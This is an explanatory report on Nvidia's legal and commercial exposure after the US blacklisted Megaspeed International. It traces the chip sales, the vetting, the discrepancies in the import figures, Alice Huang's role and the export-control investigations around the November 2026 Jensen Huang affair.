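# Nvidia's exposure to the blacklisting of Megaspeed and the Jensen Huang affair

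## The companies, the people and the events of November 2026

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips AI developers use to train and run their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over extramarital affairs and returned 11 days later. One of the affairs was with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman who had run Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed broke US export rules, and they suspect it of passing chips on to China. On 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

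### Nvidia and the controls on its chips

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993. The company was worth around $4 trillion in mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's affair* (2026). The product at issue is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model consists mostly of such calculations, so data-centre operators buy GPUs by the thousand, in servers wired together.

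Most of these chips reach their users through other firms. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes a network of distributors, cloud providers, regional partners and system integrators (companies that build chips into complete servers). Nvidia will therefore often know its immediate buyer better than it knows the company that runs the chips.

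The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. According to Mollman (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, the aim is to limit Beijing's access to computing that could have military and national-security uses. The reasoning is that developers with more and better-connected chips can train more capable models, so a country without them should fall behind. Critics point out that the policy also gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips and creates a grey market in which buyers pay a large premium for restricted ones. Huang, whose company would profit from looser rules, has argued for years that American companies should be free to compete in China. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

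Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on advanced chips under the Export Administration Regulations. These cover the first export, any later re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a country, so a chip that has left the United States is still subject to them. Whether a chip needs a licence for China depends largely on technical thresholds, such as limits on how fast it computes and exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia has designed products to stay under those thresholds. After Commerce restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company brought out weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800. When Commerce restricted those as well in late 2023, Nvidia followed with the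 H20, L20 and L2. President Trump has also loosened the controls by allowing sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to vetted Chinese customers, subject to a 25% import duty.

Export controls are harder to enforce than to write, because officials can check a sale or a shipment but then rely heavily on what buyers and resellers declare about the final user. Moving controlled goods to a forbidden user or use is called diversion. Tom's Hardware lists some of the methods US authorities have uncovered: false shipping papers, shell companies, and servers whose chips were removed after inspectors left. The main tool against diversion is the end-use check, in which US officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be, but a visit shows little more than where the chips were that day. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believes smugglers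 are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### The Entity List

Ordinary export controls depend mainly on the product and its destination, while the Entity List, which the press calls the trade blacklist, depends on who the buyer is. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), when a listed organisation is a party to a transaction, the listing adds licence requirements and removes most licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters ship some goods without applying. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the list. Its other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Licence applications for listed buyers generally face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS will refuse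 them unless there is a strong reason not to, although BIS says "exporters can always apply for a license".

A listing is a judgement about risk and does not require a conviction, or even a finding of unlawful conduct. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in Megaspeed's case. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule at length, notes that the rule does not state that a diversion took place.

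Nvidia also keeps an internal "no-sell list" of companies it will not supply. The list does not legally bind anyone else. Nvidia added Megaspeed to it in June 2025, about 17 months before the government added the company to the Entity List. During those months, no Entity List restriction prevented other suppliers from selling American technology to Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games company with ties to the Chinese state. It used to trade as 7Road International, which the US listing still includes as an alias. The firm rebranded in Singapore, moved into AI computing and called itself a "premier business partner of Nvidia". It has affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Megaspeed committed to buying billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware over a short period and became Nvidia's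 largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. The extra chips could have been waiting for an unfinished building, or they could have been going somewhere else. American investigators have been examining this gap and who really owns the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Singapore is also investigating, and both investigations were still open when Liang (2026) wrote about the listing on 24 November in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. It has also said that it is reviewing its own compliance with export controls and will work with the US government.

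Megaspeed's line of business also raises the issue of rented access, which is easy to confuse with smuggling. A company in China can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet without the chip crossing a border. The suspicion against Megaspeed is that physical chips went to China. The Commerce Department addressed rented access in a separate rule, unveiled in the week before the listing, which aims to limit Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

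### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Huang's parents sent him to the United States when he was nine. He went to school in Kentucky and Oregon and studied electrical engineering. Nvidia has made him one of the best-known executives in the AI industry. He is also the company's main public voice on China policy, which is a large part of why Congress took an interest in his private life.

Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, was Megaspeed's chief executive when US and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now (Reuters, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left The Company in August 2025*, 2026). Bloomberg has reported that she is in China. She was first seen in public with Jensen Huang at an industry party in Taipei in June 2024. According to press reports, her husband, an acquaintance of Jensen Huang's for about a decade,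 had introduced them. The New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, recruited her to collect information on Jensen Huang. China's government rejects this as a smear, and Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information.

### Chronology

The dates are American ones.

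- 2024: The Commerce Department opens an investigation of Megaspeed for possible export control violations.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
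- 30 August 2025: Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, by the company's account.
- Late 2025: Press reports make the inquiry public.
- 29 October 2026: The New York Times reports that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, as ChinaTechNews' *AI and spies* (2026) recounts.
- 8 November: Huang tells staff by email that he was unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia's board announces an investigation.
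- 11 November: The New York Times reports a second affair, with an Nvidia executive.
- 12 November: Huang resigns. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that Kress, the finance chief, takes over for the time being and that Harvey Jones becomes the board's first chair.
- 16 November: The Commerce and Justice departments issue a joint statement on the Megaspeed investigation.
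- Week of 16 November: Nvidia's board publicly rules out Huang's return.
- 23 November: The board votes unanimously to reinstate him, a reversal that Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) puts down to pressure from Trump, investors and employees.
- 23 November, hours later: The Commerce Department files the rule that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.
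- 1 December: House members question Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.
- 3 December: Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

Accounts differ by a day on two of these dates. The Straits Times dates the first New York Times report to 30 October, because it was already the 30th in Singapore when the report appeared. The joint statement is dated 17 November on the Justice Department's website, where it went up at about 7.40 that morning. But *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, by the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), described the statement's contents more than five hours earlier and gave the date of issue as the 16th.

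The entries rest on different kinds of evidence. Those for 2024 to June 2025 come from the joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). They are about as firm as anything in the affair, though the two departments issued the statement while under criticism for being slow and had an interest in showing that they had acted. The resignation, the listing and the testimony are matters of public record. The intelligence finding about Alice Huang comes from unnamed officials, and no agency has published the material behind it. Mollman cautions that the order of events does not establish that she influenced Jensen Huang's views on China, and that no public evidence shows he knew of any intelligence role. Public Trust Tracker had found no charges on the public record by 1 December, according to its running log of the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and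 its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

### How these events reach Nvidia

Nvidia is exposed through eight channels. The simplest is sales, since Megaspeed was a large customer that Nvidia no longer supplies. Another is legal liability, which depends on what Nvidia knew or should have known about where the chips were going. The joint statement describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and mentions Nvidia only as a supplier that received a request for records and then stopped selling. A third is the trade restriction, since the listing now legally restricts Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, which previously only Nvidia's own policy did.

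The spying allegation exposes Nvidia through possible access to company information. Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it had no reason to think company secrets or national security had suffered, but it announced its investigation the same day, presumably before that investigation had found much. Leadership is the fifth channel of exposure, because the company changed chief executives twice in 11 days and the man it brought back had the president's open support. Nvidia's shares quickly fell by as much as 8% after Huang's admission, cutting about $300 billion from its market value.

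Huang's testimony to Congress matters because investigators can compare his detailed answers about Megaspeed, some given under oath, with documents and other witnesses' accounts. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said her main questions were about profits and national security, not about whom Huang had slept with (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The last channel, new policy, has the widest reach because it would affect Nvidia's sales to customers who have never had any connection to Megaspeed. Commerce's November rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and several export-control bills are on course to become part of the year-end defence legislation.

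## What Nvidia sold to Megaspeed and how it vetted the buyer

Published figures for Megaspeed's dealings in Nvidia hardware range from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mostly because reporters counted different things at different points in the supply chain. Huang could not recall the amount when members of Congress asked him.

### From Nvidia to the companies that rented the chips

Server makers, rather than Nvidia, seem to have delivered the chips. In the best-documented supply chain, Nvidia supplied chips to Aivres Systems, a Californian company that builds them into servers. Aivres sold the servers to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Speedmatrix installed them in data centres where it rents space, and Megaspeed sold the computing power to its customers.

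The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) used shipping records to trace one early delivery. In June 2024 Aivres sent servers worth $25.4 million by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The servers contained H800 chips, which by then needed a licence for export to China. At the importer's address, reporters found a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it.

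The corporate-records service WireScreen identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. But legal experts told The New York Times that the listing did not stop Aivres from buying Nvidia chips, because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. In December 2026, almost two and a half years after the June 2024 delivery, an Nvidia spokesperson said that Nvidia had no plans to supply Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the firm, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

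The fullest view of the orders comes from 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals, dated 2024 and 2025, that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries the agency's breakdown. Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres were:

- 2,362 servers with H100 chips, for $578 million
- 1,088 more H100 servers, for $265 million
- 2,248 servers with the H200, a version with more memory, for $547 million
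- 818 more H200 servers (816 in the original order), for about $199 million
- 249 "computing modules" with the GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for $804 million, plus $136 million of components to go with them

These total about $2.5 billion. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled, or whether anyone obtained export licences for the orders that may have needed them.

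Most of the machines went to Malaysia. In *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026), the country's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix is a tenant in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and chips. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and it has required one to re-export high-performance American chips only since July 2025. For the first year of deliveries, US rules were therefore the main obstacle to re-exporting them. Ministry officials visited the sites, but the ministry says the visits were routine and that it never cleared either company.

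The New York Times located Megaspeed equipment at two technology parks in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The most expensive site in the internal records is a 96-megawatt one that Megaspeed agreed in May 2025 to lease from YTL DC South for seven years at $897 million. A proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology would have added 100 megawatts during 2026. There were smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, projects in Indonesia, and parts for 85 racks of Blackwell servers in Bangkok. Bridge has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant (Tom's Hardware, *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*).

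Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears in the records more often than any other customer. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese. Renting chips to such clients was broadly legal until the new rule of November 2026. According to Thairath Online, US rules let companies rent AI chips to Chinese customers for use outside China, and Nvidia sees such rentals as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. But the arrangement can become unlawful if a company buys restricted chips on a Chinese firm's behalf.

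Apex's payments bring Megaspeed close to that line. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. (Reuters' main story calls the second an order, but its breakdown calls both deposits.) Both come to about $3.5 million per unit. Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres $3.2 million for each GB300 module, not counting the extra components. If the machines are comparable, Apex's deposits covered roughly the full price of the hardware it was going to rent. In October 2025 reporters could not tell where Megaspeed had found billions of dollars for chips, and a large part of the money now appears to have come from Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

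The figures make it possible to trace one batch of machines. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025 at $3.2 million each. At that price they are almost certainly full racks, which hold 72 chips each, making 17,928 chips at about $44,850 per chip. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, which is also about $44,850 per chip (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The Apex entries include a $1.1 billion agreement to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by 28 February 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules, which matches the rated speed of one such rack in 16-bit arithmetic. The match is only arithmetic, but the most likely reading is that Aivres took the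 order in July, most of the racks reached Malaysia in November, and Megaspeed meant them for Alibaba's subsidiary.

### Why the published totals differ

Bloomberg made the most thorough count of actual imports in December 2025, and Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises it. A year later EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gave a slightly wider range. The main figures are these:

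| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | More than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix | The New York Times |
| At least $4.6 billion (136,000 chips) | 2023 to November 2025 | Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records | Bloomberg, in Cryptopolitan |
| $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion | Since 2023 | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly acquired | EconoTimes |
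| About $787 million (17,544 chips) | November 2025 | GB300 chips in Malaysian trade records | Bloomberg, in Stanciuc |
| About $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | 110 contract approvals, including deposits and loans | Reuters, in AsiaOne |

The $13.3 billion figure is a sum of contract values, and the same hardware can enter it several times. If the reading above is right, the 249 racks appear once as an $804 million purchase, again in the $136 million of components and a third time in the $1.1 billion agreement with Apex. Adding those lines gives just over $2 billion for racks that cost $804 million. The records also include about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries and a $50 million deposit refund. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, therefore warns against treating the total as completed sales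 or revenue.

The gap between the two import counts is harder to explain. Both rest on customs data that commercial services collect and resell. ImportGenius supplied The New York Times, and Big Trade Data supplied Bloomberg. Bloomberg's count includes Indonesia and runs five months longer, which brings in the $787 million batch. Without that batch, the gap is still about $1.8 billion, and Indonesian imports may not account for it. Cryptopolitan says Megaspeed reportedly completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. (The Biden administration had designed the system, and the Trump administration scrapped it.) Most of Bloomberg's $4.6 billion would be at least $2.3 billion, which is more than The New York Times counted for a full year that includes those six weeks. Either one database missed many shipments or Bloomberg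 dated purchases by something other than their arrival in port. Bloomberg's total is probably the better guide to what Megaspeed received, but neither figure has been audited.

Bloomberg also compared imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. According to inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials, its teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had also given officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low.

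"Missing" here means that nobody has publicly accounted for the chips, not that they were smuggled. Nvidia's explanation is that the rest were in warehouses, and the timing of Megaspeed's data-centre leases makes that more believable. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws between one and two kilowatts, so 136,000 of them would need roughly 200 megawatts. Megaspeed's two largest recorded sites would have supplied about that much, but it agreed to lease the YTL site only in May 2025, and the Computility site was due in 2026. A company rushing to beat a permit deadline might well buy its chips before it had anywhere to run them. But boxed chips are also much easier to move than running servers. US officials worried about this after a BIS official visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes.

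Reporters have since found restricted Nvidia hardware in China with some connection to Alice Huang. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. The New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to her. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

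These findings make diversion through Malaysia more plausible, but they don't show that Megaspeed's stock went that way, because Alice Huang had other business interests and Gigabyte has other customers. The quantities are also small compared with the gap, since 400 servers hold about 3,200 chips at the usual eight per server. Nothing in Megaspeed's internal records shows hardware reaching China.

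### What the business was worth to Nvidia

The New York Times' figure is the easiest to use for estimating Nvidia's exposure, because the newspaper compared it with Nvidia's own sales. It reported that Speedmatrix received nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology in the year to June 2025. That equals about 1.7% of the roughly $115 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business sold worldwide in its financial year to January 2025.

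The shipments' true share of Nvidia's revenue was probably lower. They continued for five months after that financial year ended, while Nvidia's sales were growing fast, so the $2 billion should be divided by more than $115 billion. Nvidia also earns revenue outside data centres. And the $2 billion is the value of finished servers at the border, which includes other companies' parts and the server maker's margin. The New York Times may have missed some shipments, which would raise the share, but even if it missed half of them, the share would be about 3.5%.

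Megaspeed bought in bursts, so its share of Nvidia's sales was higher at certain times. It bought about $1 billion of hardware in the three months after the first deliveries, equal to some 3.5% of Nvidia's average quarterly data-centre sales in that financial year. The bank Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's best computers over the following year.

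Nvidia could therefore drop Megaspeed without investors noticing the lost revenue, and the lost sales are a minor part of its exposure. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, so the company's sales staff there may have had a strong incentive to want the orders.

### The partner badge and the checks behind it

Megaspeed was an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia gives to companies that rent out computing power from its hardware. A young firm can show this status to customers, lenders and landlords as an endorsement, but it has no force under export law. According to Bloomberg, Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation.

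It is hard to see what Nvidia could have examined in four days. Megaspeed was a new company with no trading history. Nvidia may have relied on the record of the business Megaspeed grew out of, but that business was the overseas arm of 7Road, whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. Or Nvidia may have already known the people involved and treated the approval as a formality, in which case the approval would be weak evidence of vetting.

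Megaspeed used its status as an Nvidia Cloud Partner in a 2024 Mandarin presentation to investors, which claimed that the largest computing cluster of any such partner now stood in "a specific area", without naming the area. Cryptopolitan reports that investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai, for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips.

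Nvidia later checked who owned Megaspeed and where the chips were. Ownership mattered because, as The New York Times noted, Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal had it still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated by a company headquartered outside China, with "no China shareholders". Nvidia officials also said Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

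On paper this is correct. The registered owner is a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, who holds Megaspeed through another company. But reporters could not find that company. The New York Times followed one address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reports that the address of his company Monster Investment was a co-working space with no record of it. Megaspeed's human resources manager told The New York Times that Tan was never in the office and that most of the directors were based in China.

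Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said the ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned entities were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives think again. Nvidia's team seems to have established who held the shares. It would have been more useful to ask who put up the money and who gave the instructions, but there is no public sign that the team did so.

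For the second check, Nvidia sent staff to look at the hardware. It says it visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, including in the week of The New York Times' report in October 2025. It told Washington that it had been to the sites of eight data-centre operators. Two of the eight told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a visit to a site that Megaspeed had not yet moved into. Megaspeed advertises only two data centres on its website.

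Nvidia has since tightened its terms for partners. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling them to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Megaspeed, whose customers were mostly Chinese, probably would not have met this requirement.

### The no-sell decision and what Nvidia said afterwards

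By mid-2025 Nvidia had received several warnings about Megaspeed. Three people told The New York Times that US officials shared their concerns with Nvidia after the September 2024 visit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers the authorities first asked for records relating to Megaspeed in late 2024. Both warnings came before the buying rush of spring 2025. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until June, after a second and much broader request in May. The Department of Justice gives the two dates side by side without claiming that the request caused the ban, though that seems the best explanation.

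A spokesman has since told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June and that the ban still stands. He gave one exception, for parts and replacement components, which the Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send.

Nvidia's public comments later in 2025 left a different impression. In October it told The New York Times that its staff had just visited Megaspeed, had "found no evidence of diversion" and had confirmed that the company was running a small commercial cloud. It also confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed an order for months but did not explain why, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that the chips its partners had shipped were "where they are supposed to be". It added that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told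 no. By mid-December Nvidia had softened its claim, saying it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It had also inspected warehouses by then, but would not say whether the chips in them accounted for the difference.

Nvidia's comments were literally compatible with the ban on sales to Megaspeed, but they hid it. A supplier can stop selling to a customer out of caution and still truthfully say it has found no sign of smuggling. The answer that Nvidia reported from the government is also consistent with the ban if the question was whether the law required Nvidia to stop, since Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List. But someone reading that comment in November 2025 would have concluded that Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed with Washington's approval, when it had stopped five months earlier. Shareholders are now suing over the comments.

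Nvidia's claim about where the chips were is weaker. When Nvidia made it, its teams had seen a few thousand Blackwells in data centres, while import records listed tens of thousands. A month later Nvidia qualified the claim with "substantially", which suggests it knew it had overstated what the visits could prove.

According to a person familiar with the call, Teter told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. But the press made the inquiry public only in late 2025, months after Megaspeed went on the no-sell list, so publicity may explain why Nvidia kept the ban but not why it imposed it. This account comes from one unnamed source, who may have misremembered the call.

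Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the ban was not working. A further $787 million of hardware reached Megaspeed within five months. Speedmatrix ordered GB300s from Aivres in July, and Malaysian records show more than 17,000 GB300 chips arriving in November. The chips are unlikely to have been old stock, because Nvidia had announced the GB300 only in March 2025. Nvidia may have sold them to Aivres without knowing who the final buyer was, or it may have committed them before the ban. It is also possible that the no-sell list bound Nvidia's own sales staff but did little to restrain the server makers, which handled most of the trade. The dates on which Nvidia supplied the chips would show which explanation is right, but nobody has published them.

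Megaspeed was also still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, Stanciuc reported, 17 months after Nvidia had decided not to sell it anything. There could be a mundane explanation, such as different departments maintaining the partner directory and the no-sell list. But because only the directory was public, a landlord, lender or server maker looking up Megaspeed would have found Nvidia's endorsement and no sign of the ban.

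Responding to Reuters' report on the internal records, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the congressional investigations and had answered Washington's request for documents. Its spokesperson added, "Our policy is to comply with export control restrictions". On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed issued a statement under Tan's name as chairman and chief executive. It said the company had cooperated with BIS inspections and had hired a leading US law firm to conduct a full census of its chips and independently verify its compliance. Such a count has been missing since 2025, but Megaspeed is paying for this one, and it will be credible only if US officials can check the results against the serial numbers of the chips that Nvidia's partners shipped.

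## The investigations and what could make Nvidia liable

The US Justice Department, the US Commerce Department and the Singapore police are all investigating Megaspeed. None has publicly accused Nvidia of anything. If investigators prove that Megaspeed broke US export rules, they will want to know what Nvidia knew as its supplier. US law defines knowledge broadly enough to cover a company that chose not to find out.

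### The American inquiry

Commerce opened the case in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity through what the joint statement calls "proactive monitoring" for chip diversion. The two departments did not describe the activity.

In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed. Indirect sales included those made through server makers, which Nvidia's invoices to Megaspeed would not show. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month.

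The American departments call the end-use check of 24 June 2025 an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out with Singaporean officers, and they say the agents interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" check in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry says it had not known of any American interest in Megaspeed before the check, and that Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang the same day for a separate investigation. Both governments may have questioned her, but "enforcement action" is a strong term for a visit that Megaspeed apparently agreed to.

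The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce can impose fines and restrict a company's trade, but only Justice can prosecute. BIS is still involved. The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Nobody had announced charges in the Megaspeed investigation by 1 December 2026. President Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, but according to Public Trust Tracker, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed that.

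### What was legal and what was not

Megaspeed is suspected of three things that press reports often conflate: sending chips to China, really being a Chinese company, and renting computing power to Chinese customers. The law treated these very differently from one another in 2024 and 2025, when Megaspeed did most of its buying.

Sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal, even if they went through Malaysia first. By 2024 the licence requirement covered the H100 and the H800, and the much faster Blackwell chips were far over the export limits from the day Nvidia launched them. Trump later decided to let vetted Chinese customers buy the H200, but that doesn't make earlier shipments legal, and it doesn't cover Blackwell chips.

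The suspicion that Megaspeed was in practice a Chinese company has had less attention but could have larger legal consequences. Since 17 November 2023, US rules have required a licence to supply these chips to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the chips are going. If Megaspeed met that description, every restricted chip it received after that date needed a licence, including those still running in Malaysia, so investigators would not have to find any chips in China to show a violation.

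Megaspeed's ownership changed twice in the months before the rule took effect. The Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) sets out the corporate records. Megaspeed's Chinese parent incorporated it in Singapore in 2015. In March 2023, when it took its present name, all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company with the same name as Alice Huang. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and the shares belonged to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong. BIS had announced the headquarters rule in October, which gave any company that wanted to keep buying Nvidia's best chips a good reason to look less Chinese. The timing may still be a coincidence, and the reported records don't give an exact date for the second transfer.

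The records also seem to have been a poor guide to who ran the company. Singapore's government says Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police began investigating in February 2025, more than a year after she had disappeared from the lists of directors and shareholders. She is a Hong Kong resident and was not based in Singapore. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. In May 2026, Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, an investor that profits when share prices fall, so the government's description is much better evidence.

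To establish where Megaspeed had its headquarters, investigators would still need to show where people made the company's decisions, probably from emails, bank instructions and board papers. The rule does not depend on the nationality of a company's boss or customers, and many Singaporean firms have a chief executive who lives elsewhere.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally legal, but BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew the chips would train AI models for a Chinese customer's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed's customers of such use. The stricter rule of November 2026 can't make earlier rentals illegal.

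It can be hard to tell whether a rental is really a purchase. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex appears to have paid deposits roughly equal to the full price of the hardware it was going to rent. Selling Apex the same machines would have required a licence, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Investigators would want to know who controlled where the servers went, who bore the loss if they broke, and who kept them when the contract ended. A large deposit alone doesn't prove a disguised sale, since a young company with little money might well ask its biggest customer to pay up front.

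### Whether Nvidia's lawyer stopped the Commerce inquiry

On 9 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce investigators' work had stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed them to ask about the Megaspeed inquiry. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The email was not necessarily unusual, since agents sometimes talk to companies about cases that involve them. But Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS and the agents' boss, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

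The agents were alarmed, and some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure and might have tainted the case. Public Trust Tracker dates the email to August 2025 and cites an unnamed Commerce official as saying that the staff declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the messages. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce stopped work on the case, and it moved to the Justice Department.

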